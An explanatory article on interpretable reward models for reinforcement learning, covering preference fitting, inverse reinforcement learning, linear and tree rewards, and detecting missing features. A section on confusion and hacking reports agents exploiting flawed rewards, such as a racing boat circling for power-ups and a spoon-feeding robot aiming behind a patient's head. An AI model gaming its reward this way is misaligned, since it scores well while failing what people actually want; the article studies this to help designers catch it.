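# Interpretable-by-design reward models for control

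## What a readable reward model is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. A reward model scores each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its total score. Programmers can write the reward model by hand. When the goal is too hard to write down, they fit the model to human judgements instead, usually as a neural network whose workings nobody can read. The agent then pursues an objective that no person has inspected. The alternative is a readable reward model, which takes a form that a person can check, such as a short weighted sum, a small decision tree, a sum of labelled terms or a few lines of code.

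### The basic parts, on one small task

In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. The state at each moment consists of four measurements: the cart's position, its speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded during a run.

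*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses a 200-step version of the task. Each step earns a reward of 1 if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the middle of the track, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, so a perfect run has a return of 200. Many algorithms also discount future rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines discounting as multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

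Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right. Pushing the cart in either direction earns a reward of 1 on this step, but a push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, while a push to the left makes a fall more likely. The two actions therefore have different Q-values, since a Q-value is the return the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state. A person who can read the reward still cannot work out the Q-values from the reward alone, because they also depend on how the environment responds.

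### Learning the reward from people

CartPole's reward takes one line to write, but rewards for other tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express either task as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The true reward is what people actually want. Experiments use a hidden scoring function, such as the CartPole rule, in its place.

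Demonstrations are one source of data about the true reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. For example, an expert balances the pole, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which the expert's pushes would have been the best ones. Many rewards fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviours equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as a problem of partial identification. Researchers commonly respond by adding assumptions until only one candidate is left. Requiring a readable form is one such assumption, and it can exclude the true reward. Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task, and few people can steer a robot with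 many joints and a nonhuman body.

Preference comparisons require less of a person, who only has to watch two short clips and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological findings that people compare more easily and consistently than they score, partly because they don't have to remember a fixed scale. Researchers often replace the person with an oracle, a program that answers from a known true reward. This makes experiments cheap to run and easy to evaluate. But people tire and misread clips, so results with a perfect oracle probably overstate how well the method works with people.

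To turn comparisons into a reward, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. If clips A and B have returns G_A and G_B under the reward model, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B))

In one ten-step clip of CartPole, A, the pole and cart stay within their limits for four steps. In another, B, they do so for two. The formula gives the probability that a person chooses A as e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or 0.88. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the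 person chose B.

The formula uses only the difference between the returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes the returns to 54 and 52 but leaves the probability at 0.88, so comparisons of equally long clips can't determine where zero lies. Doubling every reward raises the prediction to 0.98, so the scale of a learned reward reflects how consistent the judge is as well as how much the clips differ. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the prediction of 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

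### Confusion, hacking and shaping

A reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained one for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The signed distance from spoon to mouth, unlike the plain distance, keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance tracked success about as well as the plain distance did, and the fitted reward used the signed one. It agreed with 97.6% of held-out comparisons, but it gave its best scores to moving the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. An agent trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward scored the worse agent far higher than the better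 one (277 against 124), so the failure came from the reward rather than from poor training of the agent. Rewarding something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data is called causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the version that arises in reward learning "reward confusion". Held-out comparisons are a weak check against it because they come from the same kind of runs as the training data, while the trained agent moves into situations unlike those runs.

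Reward hacking means scoring higher on the reward model while doing worse by the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward model as hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. Its smallest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward model rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no ranking reverses. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (score 1, true value 1) ranks above cleaning the other two rooms (score 0, true value 2).

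Each of those rewards consists of three numbers that anyone can read, so readability alone does not prevent hacking. By this definition, once policies may randomise, every reward model is hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when the trained agent earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving. In its traffic example, a reward for average speed leads automated cars to block a highway on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic moving but leaves the cars on the ramp stopped.

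Potential shaping can make a reward much harder to read without changing which policy is best. It takes any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces each reward r with r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). For example, if Φ is minus the pole's lean in degrees and γ = 1, a step that reduces the lean from 6 degrees to 4 adds 2 points, and a step back to 6 subtracts them. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) explains that the potentials of intermediate states cancel, so the return changes only by the potential of the starting state, provided that the potential of any final state is zero. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the order of policies stays the same. However, on a grid where the reward is 1 at the goal square and 0 everywhere else, adding terms for the distance to the goal makes a plot of the reward much harder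 to understand. Two rewards that look very different may therefore favour the same behaviour. They may still train differently in practice, because shaping can make it easier or harder to find a good policy.

### Readable by form, or explained afterwards

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes methods that produce something interpretable by design from post hoc methods, which add an explanation after training. A common post hoc tool is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the opaque model on stated inputs.

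*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on surrogates. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%. Even when two models agree on outputs, they may use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. For a reward, disagreement in 10% of cases could do more harm than that figure suggests, because training steers the agent towards the highest-scoring states, and those may be exactly where the surrogate and the reward disagree.

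Jenner and Gleave leave the opaque reward unchanged and search for potential shaping that gives a simpler version of it to plot. That version is equivalent to the original rather than an imitation of it. The method recovered simple rewards that they had disguised with shaping. Rewards learned from comparisons on the same grids still looked noisy after this processing, probably because they contained real errors that no shaping could remove.

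A reward that is readable by form needs neither step. The table shows CartPole's reward in four such forms, with illustrative weights and penalties, along with scores for two states. "Lean" is the pole's angle from upright in degrees, and "distance" is how far the cart is from the middle. The true reward is 1 for the first state and 0 for the second.

| Form | CartPole's reward in that form | Lean 10, distance 0 | Lean 4, distance 3 |
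|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 1 − 0.05 × lean − 0.1 × distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward tree | Lean over 12? Yes: 0. No: distance over 2.4? Yes: 0. No: 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled components | Pole term (−1 if lean is over 12, else 0) + track term (−1 if distance is over 2.4, else 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Code | `1 if lean <= 12 and distance <= 2.4 else 0` | 1 | 0 |

The linear reward cannot distinguish the two states because an upright pole offsets a cart beyond its limit. Adding a feature that equals 1 only when both limits hold would fix this, but then the hard part is choosing the features. The tree and the code reproduce the true reward exactly. The components rank the states correctly here and show which term was responsible, but they give a step with both faults a penalty of 2, while the true reward treats one fault and two the same.

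Code and formulas can also express rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for returning to the middle only if the cart has already visited the left end. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) does this with a small state machine. Readable formulas over the measurements determine when the machine moves from one stage to the next.

### What "readable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several senses of the word. In the strictest, a person can take in the whole model and step through its calculation in reasonable time. In a looser sense, each part of the model has a meaning. Another sense is whether anyone can say in advance that the training algorithm will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) aims for the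 strictest sense by limiting the depth of its decision trees and searching for short formulas. For this sense, a model's size matters at least as much as its type. Lipton points out that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough terms, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Rudin cites the psychologists' figure of seven items, give or take two, as the most that people can handle at once. Reward trees often have more parts than that. Bewley and colleagues regard trees of about 20 leaves as small enough to interpret whole, while Kalra and Brown found a 16-leaf tree hard to interpret. Different inputs probably explain much of the disagreement. Each test in the larger trees compares one named quantity, such as altitude, with a threshold, whereas each test in the 16-leaf tree weighs all the pixels of an image. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*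 (2023) says that tests combining several features are far harder to interpret when there are many features. Even a named input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

For rewards in particular, it also matters that a person can trace a score back to its causes and check whether the model has a given property. In a 17-leaf tree for a simulated aircraft that chases another, Bewley and colleagues traced the low score for flying below an altitude of 50 to 30 time steps in four trajectories, and from there to 49 comparisons, all of which the low-flying trajectory had lost. To confirm that the CartPole tree never rewards a cart outside its limits, a person looks at three leaves. Testing a neural network on individual states can reveal a violation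 but cannot rule one out.

### Why people want it in a reward

We cannot compute how well a learned reward matches the true reward if nobody can write the true reward down. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, argue that the assessor must then judge the learned reward by understanding its structure and its effect on learning, which an opaque network makes harder. A readable policy is not a substitute, because it shows what triggers an action but not what the action is for. It is also specific to one body in one environment, while a reward can carry over to a different robot. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds that readable rewards help with debugging, but that a reward simple enough to read may give too little feedback for efficient learning. Whether readability must reduce accuracy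 is a separate dispute, in which Rudin denies that it must.

The most ambitious claim is that a reader can catch a bad reward before anyone trains an agent on it. The usual alternative is to train a policy and watch how it behaves. Jenner and Gleave note that this can be very expensive, and that when the policy does badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault.

Kalra and Brown tested the claim on CartPole. They recorded random behaviour, had an oracle compare the trajectories by the true reward, and fitted a tree with three tests and four leaves. Under random pushes, the pole falls long before the cart leaves its permitted range, so the comparisons held little information about position. The resulting tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary at 2.4 units, the edge of that range. An agent trained on it scored a perfect 200 from the usual start near the middle,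 so watching it there would not have revealed the flaw. When the cart started between 2.35 and 2.45 units out, the average return fell to 7.7, against 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. A neural reward fitted to the same comparisons failed in the same way, with an average return of 20.7, but its flaw, unlike the tree's, came to light only after training.

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. Their tree had only two inputs, and they knew the true reward and the bias in their data before they looked at the tree. They noticed that it lacked a test on position. A reader can notice this only if they already have some idea that position should matter.

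## Fitting a weighted sum of named features

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features. To build one, a designer chooses the features, puts them on comparable scales, collects demonstrations or preference comparisons, fits the weights to that data, and interprets the result. Many engineers skip the fitting and adjust the weights by hand until the robot behaves well. Abbeel and Ng argue in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that this is difficult. A highway driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and the number of lane changes, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, they did not believe they could write down the right weights. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) still describes tuning the weights as laborious trial and error.

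Suppose a car's reward has two features, speed and clearance (the gap to the nearest other car), both rescaled from 0 to 1. The owner's true reward is 1/3 × speed + 2/3 × clearance, so clearance matters twice as much. The aim is to recover this reward, or at least behaviour that scores well under it, without asking the owner for numbers.

### Learning from demonstrations

A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of each feature along its trajectories, with later steps discounted:

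μ(policy) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector φ(s) lists the feature values in state s. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of their expected totals, w · μ. Two policies with equal feature expectations μ therefore have equal expected returns, whatever the weights w.

Near matches are nearly as good. Suppose an expert driver keeps speed at 0.6 and clearance at 0.8 on every step. With γ = 0.9 the discounts add up to 10, so the expert's feature expectations are (6, 8). A learner has (6.3, 7.6), which is a little faster and a little closer to other cars. The two points lie √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

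|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ length of w × distance between the two points

If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the length of w is also at most 1, so the learner's return is within 0.5 of the expert's. This bound doesn't require knowing the owner's true weights. Under those weights, the expert earns 7.33 and the learner 7.17.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and searches for a matching one in rounds. In each round it finds the weights that put the expert ahead of every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights put the expert ahead by more than a chosen tolerance ε. At that point, some policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. The designer can watch the policies and pick one, or have the agent choose one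 at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals close to the expert's.

All this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the features miss part of it, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest value of the missing part. The proof's estimate of how many demonstrations are needed is also very conservative. With 15 features, a discount of 0.9 and 95% confidence of losing at most 1 point out of a possible 10, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles in a simulator. The styles ranged from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible, and the learned policy reproduced each of them. There was no true reward to score against, so the evidence is how the driving looked and a comparison of feature expectations.

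### Choosing among the weights that fit

That guarantee does not cover the weights themselves. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed using linear programming to find the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the additions that make this workable, including a cap on the size of the reward and a penalty that favours rewards with few nonzero values.

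Real experts make mistakes, and then there may be no reward under which their behaviour is clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give up the requirement that the expert be optimal. They look for a probability distribution over whole paths that has the expert's average feature totals. Many distributions do, so they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond those totals. It has the form

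P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. An all-zero reward, which makes every path equally likely, no longer fits an expert who clearly favours some paths.

The program fits the weights by adjusting them step by step to raise the log-probability of the demonstrations. The slope with respect to each weight is the expert's average total for that feature minus the total that the current model predicts. If the model's drivers keep less clearance than the expert does, the weight on clearance goes up. When actions have predictable results, the log-probability has a single peak, so the starting point doesn't matter. Predicting the totals takes the most computation, because the program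 has to plan again after every change of weights.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. They then converted the weights into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so a reader can compare the penalty for a turn with the penalty for a mile. For example, each extra stretch of road between junctions adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds, on top of the penalty for its length.

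### Learning from comparisons

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, fit the weights to comparisons rather than demonstrations, and have the program compose each pair of trajectories that the person compares. Under a linear reward, a person who makes no mistakes prefers A to B exactly when

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

where φ(A) now stands for the features of the whole trajectory. Each answer therefore puts the true weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and rules out everything on the other side.

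With two features, the weights can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Doubling both weights changes no preference, so only the arrow's direction matters, and at first it could be anywhere in 360 degrees. The table shows four questions to the car's owner, with each option's features given as (speed, clearance).

| Option A | Option B | Answer | What the answer establishes | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
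| (0.7, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | A | Weight on speed is positive | 180° |
| (0.5, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.3) | A | Weight on clearance is positive | 90° |
| (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.7) | B | Clearance outweighs speed | 45° |
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.65) | A | Clearance weighs less than 2.4 times as much as speed | 22° |

After four answers, clearance must matter between 1 and 2.4 times as much as speed. The true ratio is 2.

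People make mistakes, so these cuts are too strict. Suppose the owner follows the Bradley-Terry formula with weights of 5 and 10, which keep the ratio of 1 to 2. The owner then has a 98% chance of giving the answer in the table to the second question and an 88% chance for the third, but only a 62% chance for the last, where the two options score 8.5 and 8. If the owner answers that one wrong, a hard cut permanently eliminates the true weights. The usual method instead gives every candidate set of weights a probability and, after each answer, multiplies that probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way.

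In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) represent these probabilities with 1,000 sampled candidates and limit the length of the weight vector to 1. The limit removes the freedom to double all the weights, but it also makes the largest possible difference in reward depend on the scale of the features. A designer who rescales the features therefore also changes how decisive the model assumes people are.

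### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues pick the question that removes the most volume from the space of candidates. For each possible pair of trajectories, the program calculates how much probability each answer would remove and scores the pair by the smaller amount. It then asks about the highest-scoring pair. In simulated driving tests, this method approached the right reward faster than choosing questions without regard to earlier answers.

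Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best possible question under this criterion shows the same trajectory twice. Every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so either answer removes half of the total probability, and no question can guarantee more. But the answer removes half from every candidate alike, so the program learns nothing. The method had worked in practice because its search tended to get stuck on other, more useful questions before reaching this one. Even those could be nearly unanswerable, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

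The replacement is information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. A question comparing identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the candidate weights predict one answer with confidence and half predict the other, the question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Information gain takes no more computation than the earlier criterion. It led to faster learning in simulation, and people who worked with a real robot arm found its questions easier.

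In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, composing good questions one at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question, a long wait for a volunteer. Producing them in batches of ten cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds, although part of the saving came from choosing among half a million ready-made pairs. Ten people then answered 150 questions in a driving task with four features, and 70 answers were enough for sensible steering at a fixed speed.

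*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that questions chosen mainly to reduce uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal. One reason is that two sets of weights may produce the same behaviour, and telling them apart doesn't help someone who cares only about the behaviour. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) add questions about the features themselves, because a choice between two trajectories carries little information on its own.

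### Getting to a short list of features

So far the designer has supplied the features. A long list of features is hard to read, and fitting its weights takes more data. In a grid world with 64 features, most of them irrelevant, Abbeel and Ng found that their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which features had nonzero weight.

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses each raw measurement, its square, and its product with every other measurement as candidate features. CartPole's four measurements give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the expert's average on every candidate also matches the mean and spread of the expert's states, and how the measurements vary together.

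The next step needs a label for each demonstration, but the demonstrations come without rewards. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of a path's probability is its reward minus a constant, so a path's frequency can stand in for its reward. The program estimates how typical each demonstration is of the whole set, tests how well each candidate feature predicts this estimate on its own, and keeps the best predictors. It then fits their weights by the maximum-entropy method.

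On CartPole, where the maximum return is 500, an agent trained on the short list of selected features reached 455. Training on all the candidate features gave 115, hand-picked features gave 93, and the four raw measurements gave 8. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the selected features did only about as well as the full set. On Pendulum, where the task is to swing a rod upright, the selected features (−217), the hand-picked ones (−214) and the full set (−221) had similar returns. On Acrobot, a two-link version of the task, the selected features (−135) and the full set (−132) both succeeded, while the hand-picked ones failed.

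*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, moves on to simulated walking robots. It adds products of three measurements. It also adds some clumsy trajectories with low labels, so that the test has poor behaviour to compare with. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, has 17 measurements, and the method kept 12 of their 1,139 products of up to three. The neural reward in the table comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network (here with 609 parameters) to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

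| Robot | Terms kept | Return with those terms | Return with hand-picked features | Return with neural reward | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The short rewards reached between 73% and 81% of the expert's return on three robots. On Ant they exceeded the expert's return, but returns varied by almost 1,000 between runs, so the lead is weak evidence that they are better. The comparison with the neural reward is less impressive because adversarial methods need a lot of data and had at most 150 demonstrations. All the demonstrations came from trained programs rather than people.

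The selection step tests features one at a time, so it can miss a pair that matters only in combination. It also favours features that characterise a typical demonstration, which may reflect the expert's habits rather than their goals.

### How weights mislead

The simplest way to misread the weights is to ignore units. Suppose the reward is 0.1 × speed + 2 × clearance, where speed varies between 20 and 30 metres per second and clearance between 0 and 1. Speed can change the reward by 1 point and clearance by 2, so clearance matters twice as much, even though its weight is twenty times as large. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would reduce its weight to 0.028 without changing the reward. It is therefore better to compare each weight multiplied by the range of its feature.

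Baimukashev and colleagues avoid mixed units by rescaling every measurement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights are then comparable, but they depend on who gave the demonstrations. If a careful driver keeps clearance almost constant, its standard deviation is small, so the rescaled weight on clearance is also small, however much the driver cares about it.

Correlated features are a worse problem, because rescaling doesn't help. Abbeel and Ng's simulator has five yes/no features for the car's position, one for each of the three lanes and one for the verge on each side. Exactly one of them equals 1 at any moment. Adding 0.01 to all five weights therefore raises the reward of every step by 0.01 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the differences between the five weights are meaningful. In the careful style, the weight on the right-hand verge is −0.0035,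 which looks like a small penalty, but adding 0.01 makes it +0.0065, which looks like a small reward.

The taxi features overlap in the same way. Every mile counts once under its road type, once under its speed and once under its number of lanes. A modeller could add ten seconds per mile to every road type and subtract ten from every speed class without changing any route's weighted sum. So the maximum-entropy method can determine which routes are likely, but with features like these it cannot determine the weight for a mile on a local road. That weight depends on something outside the data, such as the fitting procedure's bias toward small weights.

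Features that tend to move together cause a subtler version of the problem. If faster trips in the data always cover more ground, then weights of 1 and 0 on speed and distance fit about as well as 0 and 1, or even 5 and −4. These weightings give different rewards when the agent reaches a situation where the two features no longer move together, as with the spoon-feeding robot whose reward used the signed distance to the mouth. Keeping the whole distribution of candidate weights, as Bıyık and Sadigh do, helps because weights that can trade off against each other have a wide spread.

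A weight that suits one environment can also be alarming in another. The careful driver's highest priority was avoiding collisions, and the learned policy almost never hit anything. Yet each step in collision lowers the reward by only 0.077, while driving in the right lane rather than the middle one adds 0.024 per step. Taken at face value, three tenths of a second in the preferred lane offsets a tenth of a second in collision. The weights only had to reproduce the demonstrated driving in that simulator, where the car could nearly always steer around others. In heavier traffic, the same weights could make some collisions worthwhile.

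An odd weight sometimes comes from the person whose preferences are being fitted. Two of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten drivers had unusual preferences about collisions. One preferred crashing to leaving the road, and the other had mistaken some of the collisions for near misses. A reader could not tell from the weights alone which driver had misjudged the clips.

Products of features are easy to misread, even for the people who fitted them. Baimukashev and colleagues print the whole reward for HalfCheetah, and its largest weight, 1.59, is on forward speed, as expected. The turning speed of one joint appears only in the term −0.06 × turning speed × forward speed, and they interpret the negative weight as a penalty on effort. But when the robot runs faster than average, this term lowers the reward if the joint turns one way and raises it if it turns the other way. A penalty on effort would need the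 square of the turning speed.

Editing a weight and retraining the policy tests an interpretation of that weight more directly. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on forward speed, HalfCheetah's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17. Halving the weight lowered the average to 0.09. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the spread in speeds was about as large as the averages.

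### What a weighted sum cannot express

A reward that is linear in speed always favours either the highest or the lowest available speed. An owner who wants the car to stay near 25 metres per second needs another feature, such as the squared gap from 25. Since (speed − 25)² equals speed² − 50 × speed + 625, adding the square of speed to the list of features is enough. The same problem probably explains why the four raw measurements failed so badly on CartPole. The raw angle is negative when the pole leans left and positive when it leans right, so any weight on it rewards leaning one way. Limits still need a yes/no feature, because squares and products can only approximate a sudden drop at 12 degrees.

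A weighted sum may be unable to represent a preference about one feature that depends on another. Suppose the owner prefers fast to slow on an empty road, but slow to fast near other cars. The first preference requires a positive weight on speed and the second a negative one, so no single set of weights fits both. Adding the product of speed and closeness to other cars as a feature solves this, with a positive weight on speed and a larger negative weight on the product. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues) instead replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, but that leaves no list of weights to read.

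The fit may give no sign that a feature is missing. Bıyık and Sadigh's ball-throwing task has two baskets, one green and one red, and its features are the length of the throw, its height, the number of flips, and the distance to the closest basket. No feature records which basket is closest. Some people preferred green and others red, so their preference could appear only in the weights on these four features. Bıyık and Sadigh concluded that one group liked a long throw better than a ball in the red basket, because it was at least an attempt at the green one. That may be right, but the group may simply have wanted the green basket, with the weight on long throws standing in for the missing feature.

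## Finding and repairing missing features

In the ball-throwing task, the fitted weights did not reveal that the features failed to distinguish between the baskets. Fitting always returns the best available weights, even if none of them explain the person's behaviour well. An agent trained on the resulting reward has no incentive to account for anything the features omit. One remedy is for the robot to estimate, along with the weights, how well even the best weights could explain what the person did.

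### Detecting that something is missing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to physical corrections. A robot arm carries a cup along a planned path, and a person who dislikes the path pushes the arm. Ordinary methods compare the path's features before and after the push and shift the weights accordingly. If the push brought the cup closer to the table, the robot learns to carry it lower. But perhaps the person was pushing the cup away from their own body, and the arm happened to dip on the way. A robot with no feature for distance from people will then wrongly learn to keep the cup near the table.

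The method assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. Leaving out a constant that sets how much effort counts, the probability of a push u is

P(u) ∝ exp(−β × [w · Φ(path after the push) + ‖u‖²])

The features Φ are costs here, so lower totals are better, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. If β is 0, every push is equally likely and the features explain nothing. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the cheapest push that achieves what they want. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it. For each push, they compute the smallest push u* that would have changed the features by the same amount, and then set

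β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, and people can push in two dimensions, down and sideways. One person pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have lowered the cup just as far, so β = 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. Another person pushes with 3 units downwards and 4 sideways, so β = 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06. Most of the second person's effort had no effect on height, so they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't measure.

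To find out which values of β count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm for a known purpose, such as straightening the cup. They then computed β as if the robot had various subsets of the features. The estimates were close to zero when the relevant feature was missing and higher on average when it was present. The robot uses this data to convert a new estimate into a probability that its features explain the push. When that probability is low, it scales down its usual change to the weights.

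The estimates for known features varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. A clumsy push related to a known feature can therefore look like evidence that a feature is missing.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 12 people corrected the arm while it learned. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β left the arm's path significantly closer to the intended one than fixing β did. When the robot had the feature, there was no detectable difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task. This is expected, because the method reduces incorrect learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person intended.

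### When noise looks like a missing feature

The 2020 paper extends the method to whole demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. The program assigns a probability to every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It holds the length of the weight vector at 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table, and closeness to a laptop. Twelve people gave one demonstration each in four situations.

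| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop weights for some demonstrations, low confidence for others |
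| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, right weights from all 12 together |

The last row is a false alarm. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path drops the cup straight down and then slides it just above the surface. People lowered it gradually instead, which is a more natural way to move a cup of coffee, and each of their demonstrations looked noisy under the robot's model. Pooling all twelve fixed the problem, but the fault arguably lay in the feature's formula, which didn't match what people understood by "close to the table".

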